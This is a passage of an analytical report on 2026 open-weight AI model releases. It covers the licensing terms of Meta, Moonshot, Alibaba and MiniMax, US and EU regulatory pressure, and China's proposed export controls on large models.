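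Meta's own terms also did not fully follow the distillation argument. Zuckerberg defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Two months later, according to Lambert, Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open applied its conditions to the model's output too, leaving some doubt about whether others may train on that output.

European law is an even less likely cause. Kitson links the release to the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models, but as Constantin points out, the exemption does not cover models the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A model of this size and ability could well fall into that class, in which case Meta would gain little from the exemption.

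Chinese competition explains the August promise better than the other causes do. Politics may have affected its timing and certainly affected how Zuckerberg presented it. The extra safety training and the launch of stronger models made the release easier to approve. Meta would probably have released some kind of open Muse model anyway, because Zuckerberg had promised one in April, before Kimi K3 or the dispute over a ban, but he had not promised the weights of Meta's best model.

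### The newer models

Meta does not appear to have published the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 since September or announced a decision about them. Its developer site offers the model through the API and through Muse Code, Meta's programming tool. Muse Wonder and a version called Muse Wonder Full also remain closed. Lambert ranks them behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional tests and about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

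The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports a September interview in which Zuckerberg criticised laboratories that train more advanced models and don't release them. He was referring to models that nobody outside a company can use, and he added that not everything Meta does is open source. Kitson contrasts this criticism with Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed, but offering it as a hosted model is consistent with Zuckerberg's comments, even if it is very different from what he argued for with Llama in 2024.

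Muse Ember, launched on 9 November, does not quite fit the idea that Meta closes only its best models. Meta offers it only through the API, at $0.10 per million input tokens, and *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) emphasises that it is much cheaper than comparable models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta gives no safety reason for withholding the weights, and more likely wants to keep other hosts from undercutting its price.

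## Moonshot, MiniMax and others: weights published under tighter licences

Meta probably kept Muse Ember closed to stop other hosts from undercutting its price. A developer can instead publish the weights under a licence that bars large hosts from selling access without a deal. Moonshot, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral all did this with their largest open models between July and October 2026. The Chinese developer MiniMax went further and required permission for any commercial use.

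### How a licence restrains someone who has the file

A licence permits people to use the weights on certain conditions. If a user breaks the conditions, the developer can sue for copyright infringement or breach of contract, but neither claim is sure to succeed. Whether copyright covers weights is unsettled, because a training program produced the numbers. A contract binds only people who agreed to it. Meta can more easily prove agreement for Muse Spark Open because people must request access on Hugging Face before downloading the model, according to the software company Mixpeek. Copies that users repost elsewhere may not have this requirement.

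The developer also has to notice the violation. People who run a model at home and companies that use one behind their own firewall leave no public trace. A hosting company has to advertise the models it sells, and its business customers may ask whether it has the right to sell them. It also has enough money to be worth suing and probably wants early access to the developer's next model. Licences therefore restrain large hosts much more than individuals.

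Few individuals could use the weights of the biggest models anyway. Alibaba's Qwen team published the 2.4 trillion weights of Qwen3.8-Max on Hugging Face, which at one point counted 978 downloads in a month, compared with millions for OpenAI's much smaller gpt-oss-120b.

### Earlier limits from Meta and Stability AI

Llama 2's licence required companies to get Meta's permission if they had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released. Companies that grew past the limit later did not need permission. The condition affected almost nobody except a handful of Meta's largest rivals.

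Meta later used a licence to exclude people by location. When it released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it did not license the versions that handle images to individuals living in the European Union or companies based there. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built on those models. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation for holding such models back. The weights were the same everywhere, so the exclusion mattered mostly to European companies that cared about complying with the licence.

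Stability AI tried to charge far smaller users. In June 2024 it published Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an image generator, for non-commercial use, and sold small businesses and artists a $20 monthly licence limited to 6,000 images a month. Users objected to the limit and to unclear rules for fine-tuned versions. Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, temporarily banned everything based on the new model. In July Stability AI removed the image limit and made commercial use free for anyone with less than $1 million in annual revenue, but larger businesses still had to pay. Users had some power over Stability AI because their fine-tuned versions made its models popular, and they could keep using its older models.

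### Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3

Even Moonshot's mild licence for Kimi K2, which includes a rule about crediting the model, was vague enough to worry some specialists. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a message to an open-source licensing mailing list, Duan (2025) asked whether the licence would cover someone who used Kimi to clean the training data for a different model, and how anyone would count monthly users when licensees could pass the software on.

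Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 11 days after launching the model on its own servers. The licence, on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, keeps the rule about crediting the model and adds one for "Model as a Service" companies, which let customers run or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have more than $20 million in combined revenue over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose.

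All of a company's revenue counts toward the $20 million, even if K3 brings in very little of it. Companies that only pass requests to another host, or that build a model into a specific feature of their own product, don't count as running a hosting business. But a company that runs a large hosting business needs an agreement to use K3 in its other products too. Microsoft would apparently need one to put K3 into Word, while a software company of the same size with no hosting business would not.

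Anyone may use K3 internally for free, as long as no third party gets access to the model, its abilities or its output. Taken literally, this exemption is narrow for a large host, because selling code that its programmers wrote with K3 would give a third party access to the model's output.

Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Commenters on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page made a similar complaint. One wrote that a company small enough to be exempt could not afford to run K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, and called it essentially "a licensable model". That description is fair for hosts, but not for a bank that wants to run K3 on its own data, because the bank owes Moonshot nothing.

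### Alibaba, MiniMax and Meta

Alibaba's $50 million threshold for Qwen3.8-Max is also based on a company's total revenue over 12 months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. It applies to companies that host models or sell an "AI work assistant". Alibaba released the much smaller 27-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0, so anyone can host it for free.

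Alibaba is stricter about another of its smaller models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Under its licence, companies that sell hosting or work assistants need permission whatever their revenue. The licence defines a work assistant as a product mainly for coding or office work, and gives Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. A translation tool doesn't count. Alibaba is clearly protecting particular products from competitors that might use its model. It may have left out a revenue threshold because small hosts can afford to run a smaller model, though it has not said so.

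MiniMax's licence for its M2.7 model affects many more companies. The full text, listed in the software licence catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB as *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*, requires written authorisation for any commercial use, even by a tiny business. Individuals may run the model themselves for coding or experiments, and universities and nonprofits may use it for non-commercial research. The terms are unclear for a freelance programmer who runs M2.7 at home to write code for a client, because they permit personal use, including coding, but forbid unauthorised use mainly meant to earn money.

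ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax MIT Variant 2025* classes one of MiniMax's earlier licences as permissive. An article on BestHub links the tighter new licence to the cheap coding subscriptions that Alibaba Cloud, Baidu Cloud and ByteDance's Volcano Engine were selling on top of open models. BestHub also reports that MiniMax revised the new licence after complaints, much as Stability AI had done.

Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open is closer to Moonshot's. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that a company needs a separate agreement if it sells the model as a hosted service and has had more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. Developers may adapt the model or include it in their own software for free, but their products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. The licence also bans military and critical infrastructure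 uses.

DeepSeek asks for much less, since its MIT licence for R1 only requires users to keep the copyright notice. Forkast's *Alibaba pioneers revenue share on open weight models* describes DeepSeek's licence as a custom one that is royalty-free and irrevocable, which sounds more like the licence DeepSeek used before R1. Neither licence would require a host to pay DeepSeek.

### What a $40 million host would owe

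A hypothetical independent hosting company had $40 million in total revenue over the past 12 months. It wants to add another model and expects to earn $5 million a year from selling access to it.

| Model | May the company host it without a separate deal? | What it would owe on $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | Nothing |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | Nothing |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Yes, because it is below $50 million | Nothing |
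| Kimi K3 | No, because it is above $20 million | Up to $1.5 million, if Moonshot gets 30% |
| Muse Spark Open | No, because it is above $20 million | Whatever it agrees with Meta |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | No, at any revenue | Whatever it agrees with Alibaba |
| MiniMax M2.7 | No, at any revenue | Whatever it agrees with MiniMax |

Reuters' *Exclusive-China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported in August that Moonshot was seeking a revenue share of up to 30% from the three American companies. That figure isn't in the licence, and a smaller host might negotiate a different share.

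If the company's total revenue were only $15 million, it could also host Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open for free. If a larger group with $1 billion in revenue then bought the company, it would need Moonshot's permission again, because Moonshot counts affiliates. At $60 million it would need a deal for Qwen3.8-Max as well. Forkast reported that Alibaba had not settled on a rate.

A revenue share can also raise the price customers pay. Suppose the company must charge $10 per million output tokens to cover its costs and make a reasonable profit when there is no fee. If Moonshot takes 30% of the price, the company has to charge $10 divided by 0.7, or about $14.29, to keep the same amount. Moonshot itself charges $15, so the fee cuts the discount the company can offer from a third to about 5%.

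Prices on the day Moonshot released the weights fit this calculation. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies selling K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts, and most charged the same price as Moonshot. Hosts may have copied Moonshot's price at first and cut theirs later, so one day's prices can't show how much the licence reduced competition.

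### Collecting the money

Exploring ChatGPT, citing Reuters, reports that the American cloud company DigitalOcean has a commercial agreement with Moonshot and that the Chinese company Chinasoft has a revenue-sharing one. Neither company disclosed its percentage. Moonshot had made such arrangements before its licence required them. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor was using the earlier Kimi K2.5 through the host Fireworks under an "authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

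The talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google were at an early stage in late August. According to Reuters, the unresolved questions included access to data and how to audit customers' token use. Only the host sees all of that use, so if the company in the example reported $4.5 million in sales instead of $5 million, Moonshot would lose $150,000 a year and might never find out. Moonshot can demand audits in a contract, but a large cloud company has little reason to let a small supplier inspect its systems.

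Large cloud providers also have alternatives. They can offer DeepSeek's models without paying a licence fee, or keep selling Kimi K2 under its older licence. But Moonshot needs these providers because they are the main way to reach business customers, few of whom are likely to run a model as large as K3 themselves. Moonshot's bargaining position depends mostly on how much better K3 is than the models providers can use for free, and that advantage may not last long.

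Meta is in a stronger position. It launched Muse Spark Open with its own list of hosting partners, including Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten, and made the weights available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft the same day. Meta has not published what, if anything, the hosts pay.

Charging hosts also creates a legal risk for Moonshot. An American host could previously download a Kimi model and sell access to it without dealing with the company. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks that courts might treat such a download as a transfer of information that the government cannot easily prohibit. A contract to share revenue is plainly a business transaction, which the government could block on national security grounds or through sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. If that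 happened, American hosts might be unable to pay Moonshot, and the licence would then stop them from selling K3. Under a permissive licence, they could at least argue that downloading the model was only a transfer of information.

### Does a tighter licence replace closure or prepare for it?

Alibaba and Meta adopted these licences after keeping their flagship models closed, so the new terms give outsiders more access than they had before. According to Webster, Alibaba is following Moonshot's example in seeking a share of the revenue of companies that host its models.

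Moonshot, MiniMax and Mistral moved from looser licences to tighter ones. This could be the first step towards closing their models, but Moonshot has good reasons not to go further. Interconnected reports that Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. Moonshot also lacks the computing power to serve everyone who wants K3, and had to pause new sign-ups after the launch. If it had kept K3 closed, it would have lost those customers, but now another company can serve them and pay Moonshot part of the revenue.

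These contracts could eventually make open release unnecessary. Once Moonshot has agreements with all the important hosts, it could give them its next model privately and collect the same fees. Mistral did something similar when it let businesses install Medium 3 without publishing the weights. Moonshot would lose publicity and the researchers and companies that use its models internally for free, but it would keep its paying customers. High licensing revenue would therefore be evidence that the contracts work, but not that Moonshot still needs to publish weights to get them.

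Moonshot's handling of its next flagship, after the large hosts have signed, will be the best evidence. If it publishes the weights about as quickly as it did for K3, which took 11 days, the licence is probably helping to pay for open release. If it waits several months or starts charging for internal use, it is probably moving towards closure. The accounts Moonshot publishes for its planned share sale could also show whether hosts' payments cover a useful part of its training costs. If the payments don't, Moonshot will be under more pressure to close its models, especially once it has enough chips to serve customers itself.

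For now, Alibaba and Meta seem to be using tighter licences instead of withholding weights, and Moonshot probably is too. MiniMax's licence is harder to see that way, because a business that wants to use M2.7 already has to ask permission, much as it would for a closed model, although it can inspect the weights first. MiniMax could stop publishing the weights without losing any customer who currently pays for a licence, except those who insist on testing the model before buying.

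## The United States and the European Union: official pressure without a ban

If Moonshot signs contracts with American hosts, the US government could block those contracts. It has far less control over weights that are already public. It can forbid American companies to host a model or pay its developer, and it can ban the model from its own offices, but it can't delete copies abroad and would struggle to find private copies at home. To stop a release altogether, a government has to act before publication and have jurisdiction over the developer.

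### American policy before 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. The agency assessed their marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It wanted the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

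On 13 January 2025 the Biden administration published its "diffusion rule", which put export controls on advanced chips and on the weights of some closed models. According to *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the rule broadly excluded models with public weights. A company might therefore need a licence to send a closed model's weights to a data centre abroad, but not to post an equally capable model for anyone to download.

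Controls on open models would have been hard to enforce, which is a reason for the exclusion even if it looks perverse. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that people would get around such controls and that the controls might reduce American influence. It favored deciding how to release each model based on that model's risks.

In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration said it would revoke the rule (The Washington Times, 2025). The Commerce Department drafted a replacement but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Freifeld of Reuters. That draft dealt with chip exports, as does a rule the department issued on 16 November. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the November rule as restricting sales to certain foreign data centres.

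### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, and another official pushed for a clause against compulsory licensing. The clause, as quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), covers the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models, which would include posting weights online.

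But the clause limited officials only under that part of the order, and they had other powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

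Officials were worried about hacking. Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. If Stamos was right, the directive took the model away from its customers without preventing anyone from using other models for hacking.

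On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, only customers approved by the government could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that there were about 20 of these customers. OpenAI said Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold, and that this kind of approval process should not become the "long-term default".

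CNBC reported in July that the administration was deciding which companies got early access to frontier models. A White House official told the network that the administration does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). Both statements can be true if officials choose the early customers and leave the final launch to the company. But for a company waiting for permission to widen access, this may differ little from needing approval to release.

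### What this means for someone planning to publish weights

Anthropic and OpenAI could comply because their models were on their own servers. They could limit a model to 20 customers, turn it off for three weeks and turn it on again. A developer can do none of this once it has posted a model's weights. If an American company were about to publish the weights of a model as capable as Fable 5 and received the same directive, it could comply only by not publishing them.

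The company might win in court, because American export rules generally exempt information that is already public, so the government's case is weaker after publication than before. But the government had already treated letting someone question a model in California as an export, and sending them the weights looks more like one. Few companies would want to litigate this in the week of a launch.

The vetting framework, which officials showed to selected companies on 4 August, covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports a passage saying that nothing in the framework restricts open models once they are released. Companies that submit a model have to store it in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log who uses it. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models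 From Government Review*, adds that executives thought it risky to skip the voluntary review, especially if someone found a safety problem afterwards.

This exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, since testing before release is most useful for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposed a ban on open models but argued that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. The reasons for the exemption seem to be political. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

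Developers also cannot rely on the exemption for long. At the same August meeting, officials said they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The White House had still not published the document as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The exemption also applies only to a voluntary review, so it does not stop the Commerce Department from sending another directive like the one Anthropic received.

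### The July proposals to restrict Chinese models

Trump administration officials considered acting against Chinese open models in 2025, but colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked every proposal. Some of those colleagues had left by July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and the idea of a ban came back, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

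| Measure | What it would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, a trade blacklist | Require a licence to export American goods or technology to the developer | A panel approved adding DeepSeek; the administration held off in June 2026 |
| Financial sanctions | Stop Americans from doing business with the developer | The Treasury secretary threatened them in July 2026 |
| Ban on cloud companies' dealings | Keep American cloud companies from working with the developer | Officials discussed it in July 2026 |
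| Conditions on hosting | Make American hosts guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | Officials dropped it in 2025 |
| Official warning | Discourage companies from using the models | Officials dropped it in 2025 |
| Limits on government use | Keep the models out of federal agencies | Bills were before Congress in October 2026 |

The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, so it doesn't stop them from downloading the company's open weights. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025, yet Hugging Face's investigators could still run Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on their own machines 18 months later. Listing a company would probably deter large cloud providers, which need technical contact with the developer and have government contracts to protect. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration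 held off on listing DeepSeek to avoid friction with Beijing.

Sanctions would hurt Moonshot more, because it wants American hosts to pay it. The stated reason for sanctions was distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that several people doubted this was possible, because Fable had come out so recently and had been offline for part of the time since. The timing is a reason to doubt that Moonshot relied much on Fable 5 in particular, but it could have used earlier Claude models.

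### The industry letter

Twenty-five companies and organisations published a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on Friday 24 July. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the weekend. That left Anthropic as the only leading AI laboratory that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

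The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because nobody controls them after release. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, that outsiders can find flaws in an open model more easily, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It asks the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, and to punish unlawful copying of closed models without restricting distillation in general. The letter never mentions China, although the signatories were responding to proposals about Chinese models.

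Many of the signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model, and Microsoft rents out the computers. OpenAI's reasons for signing are less obvious, because it sold closed models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, says that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. OpenAI could still sign without directly contradicting itself, because the letter defends open models in general and OpenAI had published gpt-oss.

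### Anthropic's refusal to sign

Dario Amodei objected to both the ban and the letter on 27 July, in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for war or repression, which it could do with a secret model that no American business uses. He also fears that criminals will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, but criminals would not obey a rule about what American businesses may use. A ban would therefore protect American AI companies from competition without addressing either danger.

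Amodei proposed three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but doubted that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers, especially in biology.

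Critics replied that these measures would achieve much of what a ban would. Masnick argued that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open models good. Masnick also said it was nonsense to call distillation, which is learning from another model's answers, theft, particularly for a company that built a library of pirated books and had to pay authors a large settlement. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, accused Anthropic of making the letter's argument on its own behalf in June, when the government took Anthropic's strongest model offline. That comparison is loose, because a company can object to one abrupt order and still want a law on testing.

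Amodei's statement is harder to reconcile with reports from Washington. An unnamed source told Axios that leading AI laboratories "or their allies" approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. The source did not name Anthropic, and a company can seek restrictions on Chinese rivals without seeking a ban, as Amodei openly does on chips and distillation. The reports explain why critics were unwilling to take his denial on trust, but they don't show that it is false.

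The proposal for compulsory testing matters most for open release because an open model would have to pass without the filters and monitoring that protect a hosted one. A regulator applying the same safety limit to both could approve a model for hosted access but refuse to let its developer publish the weights. Above some level of ability, a testing law could work much like a ban on open models, even if nobody intended one. Amodei says the tests should settle whether open models are riskier, and points to research on training methods that might make them safer. If those methods work, open models could be at less of a disadvantage in the tests.

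### What Washington decided

After the outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by 15 October it had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation or banned commercial use of Chinese open models. Zhou also describes new defences that Anthropic said had cut the reasoning text others could extract from its models by 90% to 99%. Sacks suggested that such defences made government action less necessary.

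Congress was considering narrower limits. A House bill introduced on 1 October, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese AI models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would require the Defense Department to avoid models from ten named Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and models substantially derived from theirs. An American contractor that fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models to sort maintenance records could then lose its military customer, even if it ran the model on its own machines. Neither proposal was law when Zhou wrote.

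On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published findings on Chinese models in a joint report with another committee. The report concluded that American companies already used the models widely, that much of this use was hard to track, and that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance. The foreword compares the models with equipment from China's Huawei, which small American phone carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked. The committee's recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models are running where, and making illicit extraction costly. If use is as hard to track as the committee says, a ban would mostly affect companies that openly sell or advertise the models.

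### Where the EU's open-source exemption ends

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. They have to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

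As Constantin points out, the exemption does not cover models classified as posing systemic risk, meaning that their abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also classify models trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk.

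By a common estimate, training takes six operations per token for each weight the model uses. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion weights per token, so it would reach the limit after 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 42 billion), or about 40 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on roughly 36 trillion, so a flagship model of this design could easily exceed the limit. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta published in 2024, took nearly four times the limit.

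The publisher of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Act does not forbid publication, but some of these duties fit open weights badly. Protecting a file from theft achieves little when anyone can download it, and a developer may never hear about an incident on somebody else's server. The Commission can fine a developer and require it to withdraw a model from the market.

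Several of the largest open-weight models probably don't qualify for the exemption anyway. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not count as open source if it requires some commercial users to negotiate separate terms. That would exclude Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Muse Spark Open, whatever their level of risk. Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta chose these licences to earn money from hosts, and evidently valued that income more than the exemption.

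### Have these measures stopped any release?

No developer is known to have withheld weights because of the American measures or the EU's rules on systemic risk. Meta published Muse Glimmer six days after officials previewed the vetting framework, and Muse Spark Open in October. The American start-up Reflection released Beam, with 501 billion weights, the same month. Mistral, based in Paris, published Large 4 two weeks after Meta's release. Meta has not publicly blamed the AI Act for its indecision over Muse Spark 1.3.

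The closest case is Llama 3.2, whose licence excluded Europeans from some versions, but Meta still published the weights.

These releases are weaker evidence about models that could match Fable 5 at hacking, because no American developer has tried to publish one. A company might also drop a planned release after a private conversation with officials and never mention it. The American restrictions had one visible effect in the opposite direction when Mistral used Anthropic's shutdown to persuade customers that they needed weights of their own.

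American law can reduce what Moonshot and Alibaba earn from publishing weights, but only the Chinese government can forbid the release itself.

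## China: from talks with companies to draft export controls

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on large AI models. Under the draft, developers could publish weights almost as soon as they filed the paperwork, while companies that gave a model privately to a foreign customer would face heavier conditions. Some observers wondered whether the proposal meant the end of China's large open-weight models, but the draft doesn't support that reading. The government had encouraged open release until then, and its reasons still applied.

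### Why Beijing has favoured open weights

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Cheung and Wang, who take the remark from a document on GitHub, also report that the four largest American technology companies put at least $350 billion into AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts put in less than $40 billion. Liang had reason to complain to investors about a shortage of hardware, but the spending gap is very wide. The gap doesn't refute the Takshashila Institution's claim that China has spare capacity, because a country can own few chips and still leave some idle. If the shortage is real, open weights help Chinese companies improve their models as well as serve users, because outside developers do part of the work of improving them.

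Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's lead rests partly on CUDA, the programming platform that most AI developers use and that runs only on Nvidia's chips. When a strong model's weights are public, Huawei and its Chinese competitors can tune their chips and software to it. Liang said they were "rapidly dismantling" Nvidia's advantage, though it still took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

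Open weights are also useful to the Chinese state. A ministry, bank or army unit that has the weights can run the model offline and fine-tune it on classified data, and no provider can cut off its access. At a legal roundtable in May 2026, Gu Lingyun of Peking University called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

Beijing wants Chinese organisations to have the weights because chipmakers and state institutions need them, but meeting that need doesn't require open release. A developer could give the weights to Huawei or a ministry under contract, much as Mistral let businesses install its closed model Medium 3.

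Influence abroad depends on publication, or at least on very wide distribution. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that promises to help developing countries obtain AI. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, an earlier Chinese-led institution, except that members can already download the main benefit, Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Alibaba's Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries which adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. This is more a hope than a finding, since Singapore can fine-tune Qwen without adopting any Chinese rules.

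### From a court roundtable to the commerce ministry

The Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court held the roundtable where Gu spoke. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control there. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face substantive export controls. Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or be opened only within a strictly limited circle.

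Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. Neither proposal was government policy, but a journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the roundtable, which suggests that officials were willing to let the idea be discussed.

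By then the commerce ministry was working on its own controls. On 8 July, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies over the previous month to discuss limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. The report cited three unnamed people, one of whom said officials also talked about treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. The scope was undecided, and the limits might apply only to future models.

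Two of the sources said officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to attack Chinese systems. That gives China a reason to want a comparable model of its own, and perhaps to keep it within the country, but little reason to withhold weaker models from Americans who already have Mythos.

Beijing was also worried about losing companies. Manus, a start-up that built a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities ordered the companies to undo the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. The Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) treats the case as an important push towards the October controls.

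On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster points out that the same speech called for "security and controllability" and ended with a warning about loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed. Webster concludes that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. This is easier to defend than some people's interpretation of the speech as a firm commitment to open weights.

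Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 ten days later, a day ahead of its own schedule.

### What Announcement No. 48 covers

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48 of 2026, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministries sort the AI technologies into large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

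The ministries want to ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict 26 across all three fields. Some of the bans concern AI, including one on AI that generates malicious code and keeps changing it. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account of the state broadcaster CCTV, lists two more. One would cover any large model trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and the other would cover high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

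The restricted AI technologies include tools for finding software flaws, fast connections for large computing clusters, and large models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds designs for AI chips with stacked parts. A large model also counts as restricted if it meets any one of three conditions:

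- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

The computing limit is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. A model built like Muse Spark Open would need about 400 trillion training tokens to reach it, more than ten times what Alibaba used for Qwen3, so a large Chinese model is likely to meet the size condition first. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both meet it, and 荣 also says Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion weights.

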